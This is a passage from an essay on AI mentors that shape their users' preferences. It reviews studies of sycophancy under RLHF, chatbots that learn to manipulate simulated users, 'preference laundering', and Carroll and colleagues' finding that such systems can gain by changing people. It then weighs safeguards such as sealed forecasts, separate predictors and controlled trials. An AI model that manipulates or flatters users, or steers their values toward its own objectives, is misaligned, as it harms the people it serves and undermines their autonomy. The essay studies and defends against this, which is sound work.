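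All the users in this study were simulated, and the models are now old, although the larger Gemma 2 models developed the same problems. Newer work adds mostly theory and warnings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data biases the reward and makes a model's behaviour drift, and warns that such systems could reinforce users' misconceptions. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) studied models competing for simulated audiences and warns that such models could shape people's preferences. It also notes that real people have outside knowledge and can penalise invented claims, which might reduce the problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes, but does not measure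 it.

Training can therefore teach a model to manipulate simulated users, and the trials described earlier showed that chatbots can influence what real people do and think. None of these studies followed real people for months while a mentor learned from their reactions.

### Influence is part of the job

A mentor that never influenced the engineer would be useless. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that someone is at risk of a disease in order to prevent it. Similarly, if the mentor warned the engineer that she was heading for exhaustion and she cut her hours, the forecast would turn out wrong because the warning worked. Developers who rewarded only accurate forecasts would discourage useful warnings.

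Gwern proposes keeping the drift in a guardian angel's values slow enough not to matter much in one lifetime, and having the model ask its principal when it is unsure. This works if the principal's values stay independent of the model's. If her values drifted with the model's, she would approve of each change. A change of 0.05 standard deviations a month would be hard to notice, but it would add up to 3 standard deviations in five years.

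### Which self should judge?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what it would mean to serve someone whose preferences change. In its model, each state of mind the person could reach has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same action can then be good according to one state's reward function and bad according to another's.

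In one example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then values each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step, the total is positive by the third exposure. Carroll and colleagues proved that, in simple cases where the change is permanent and the changed person would be more satisfied on average, such a system always has an incentive to change someone if the period is long enough. A mentor working over many years would have plenty of time for the later gains to outweigh the initial loss.

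Judging by the earlier self can also go wrong. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that stuck to his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards:

| What counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|
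| Her satisfaction at each moment, by her preferences at that moment | It can pay to change her into someone easier to satisfy |
| The final self's verdict on everything | Any change counts as a success if she ends up approving of it |
| The initial self's verdict on everything | It can lock in early mistakes, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
| The selves she would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping her improve on that path, and can still push her off it |
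| Her satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on her preferences allowed | Often it allows little except doing nothing |
| The next moment only | It ignores later costs, as when clickbait gets attention now but loses trust |
| One privileged self, such as a fully informed one | Somebody has to choose that self, and serving it can still lead her away from it |
| Every possible self agrees that the result is at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

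The last standard would exclude even the three-month trial in the earlier invented example, though it seems the safest. If we treat the engineer's hopes to lead and to design as two people she might become, the trial is worth 9 to the leader and −1 to the designer. If she would have declined the post without the mentor, the designer would veto the trial, because declining is worth 0 to the designer. If she would have accepted, the leader would veto it, because accepting is worth 10 to the leader. A standard that rejects such a cautious suggestion is too strict for a mentor, though it might suit advice that is hard to reverse.

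None of the engineer's past, present or later selves seems fit to judge a change alone. Each one's opinion is still evidence, and a mentor could treat disagreement among them as a reason to slow down. If her old notes, her present opinion and her later opinion all supported a change, the case for it would be much stronger than if only the last did. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people with no theory that settles such questions still manage to help friends whose preferences change.

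### Values formed through conversation

Kanwal and Tran go further, arguing that people form preferences partly by acting, using tools and answering questions, rather than simply holding preferences that an AI system then discovers or disturbs. Even asking the engineer whether she wants to lead may therefore help to create the wish. On this view, a mentor can't avoid influencing its user, so the question is which kinds of influence are acceptable.

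They propose five limits. A system should avoid setting someone's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, leave them with a life they later endorse, restrict how far it shifts their preferences, avoid increasing their factual errors, and protect their future options when it is unsure what they want. For the third limit, they compare the preferences a person is expected to have with the system to those expected under some baseline, and cap both the gap at each step and the total of the gaps over time. If the mentor made the engineer's wish to manage stronger than under the baseline by 1 point in the first month, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, the total counted against the cap would be 6 points.

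A cap like this restricts good and bad influence equally, and it needs a sensible baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no tutor, and they accept that leaving people alone is a poor baseline for those whose present preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Averages can also hide influence. If a mentor were equally likely to push someone 20 points towards management or 20 points away, the expected shift would be zero.

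The limit on factual errors seems the most practical. If the mentor told the engineer that managers at her firm never do design work, someone could check that claim. "You aren't a leader" is harder to check. The mentor could reasonably describe what it had observed instead, for example that she had avoided two difficult conversations that month.

### Sealed forecasts and silence

A mentor could record its forecasts before giving advice and keep them from the engineer until the result was known. The forecast itself then couldn't influence her, and the mentor couldn't rewrite it afterwards. But the belief behind the forecast would still shape the advice. In the small-projects example, the mentor could record a prediction that she would refuse, then discourage her, and still be right 90% of the time.

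Sealing works better if the mentor sometimes gives no opinion. For small decisions, software could choose at random whether the mentor gives one. Suppose the mentor's estimate of the probability that she hopes to lead had already fallen to 10%. If she then agreed to two projects while it stayed silent, the first row of the table would apply, and the estimate would rise to 63%. However, she would sometimes miss a useful warning, and she couldn't correct a mistaken forecast while it was sealed. This method also misses lasting influence, because she may still remember the mentor's judgment in March that she isn't a leader.

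### A separate predictor

Developers could also train one model to predict the engineer and another to advise her. The adviser would never see the forecasts or be rewarded for their accuracy, so training would not encourage it to make her predictable. It could still learn to flatter her if her approval was its training signal. The predictor would also learn from behaviour that the adviser had already influenced, and might correctly forecast refusals that the adviser had caused.

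In the recommender simulation, Carroll and colleagues trained such a predictor on records of users' choices under a mixture of recommenders. It predicted fairly well how tastes would change under random recommendations. It overestimated the total of the manipulative long-term system's three values, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but correctly ranked that system below the one trained on all three values. The predictor needed records from several different recommenders and a correct or nearly correct assumption about how tastes lead to choices. One mentor talking to one person produces much less varied data.

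A second model would also cost more, and another system would hold her private records. If developers built both models on the same language model, they might make the same mistakes. A predictor good enough to measure the adviser's influence could also help the adviser, if it had access, to find remarks that would persuade her.

### People without the mentor

To know how the mentor has changed someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) makes a similar point about forecasts that affect the data they are tested on, where finding the best one means comparing how each would do on the data it would have produced. A company could randomly give some applicants the mentor now and others a year later. Before the second group got it, interviewers who didn't know which group people were in could ask everyone about their hopes. If the first group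 had become less interested in leading than the second, the mentor would be the likely cause.

Half of the applicants would have to wait, and researchers would learn little about the engineer herself from the comparison. They could also miss influence on a few people. If the mentor shifted 2% of its users by one standard deviation and didn't change the rest, the average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 39,000 people in each group. Opposite shifts would cancel out here too, so researchers would need to look at the spread of changes as well as the average. Over time, people without the mentor might pick up its ideas from colleagues who use it.

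The engineer could instead take regular breaks from the mentor, on dates chosen in advance so that she didn't stop only when she was annoyed with it. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised trial in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Time away can therefore reveal effects that are hard to see during ordinary use. A month without the mentor might show whether the engineer could still make decisions on her own, or whether her enthusiasm for a plan depended on frequent encouragement. But she might need the mentor's help during that month.

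Breaks are much less useful for detecting influence that lasts. If she still thought after a month that she wasn't a leader, she might have learned something true about herself or come to believe what the mentor had told her. She would learn more if she also ran a small project during the break, without hearing the mentor's opinion.
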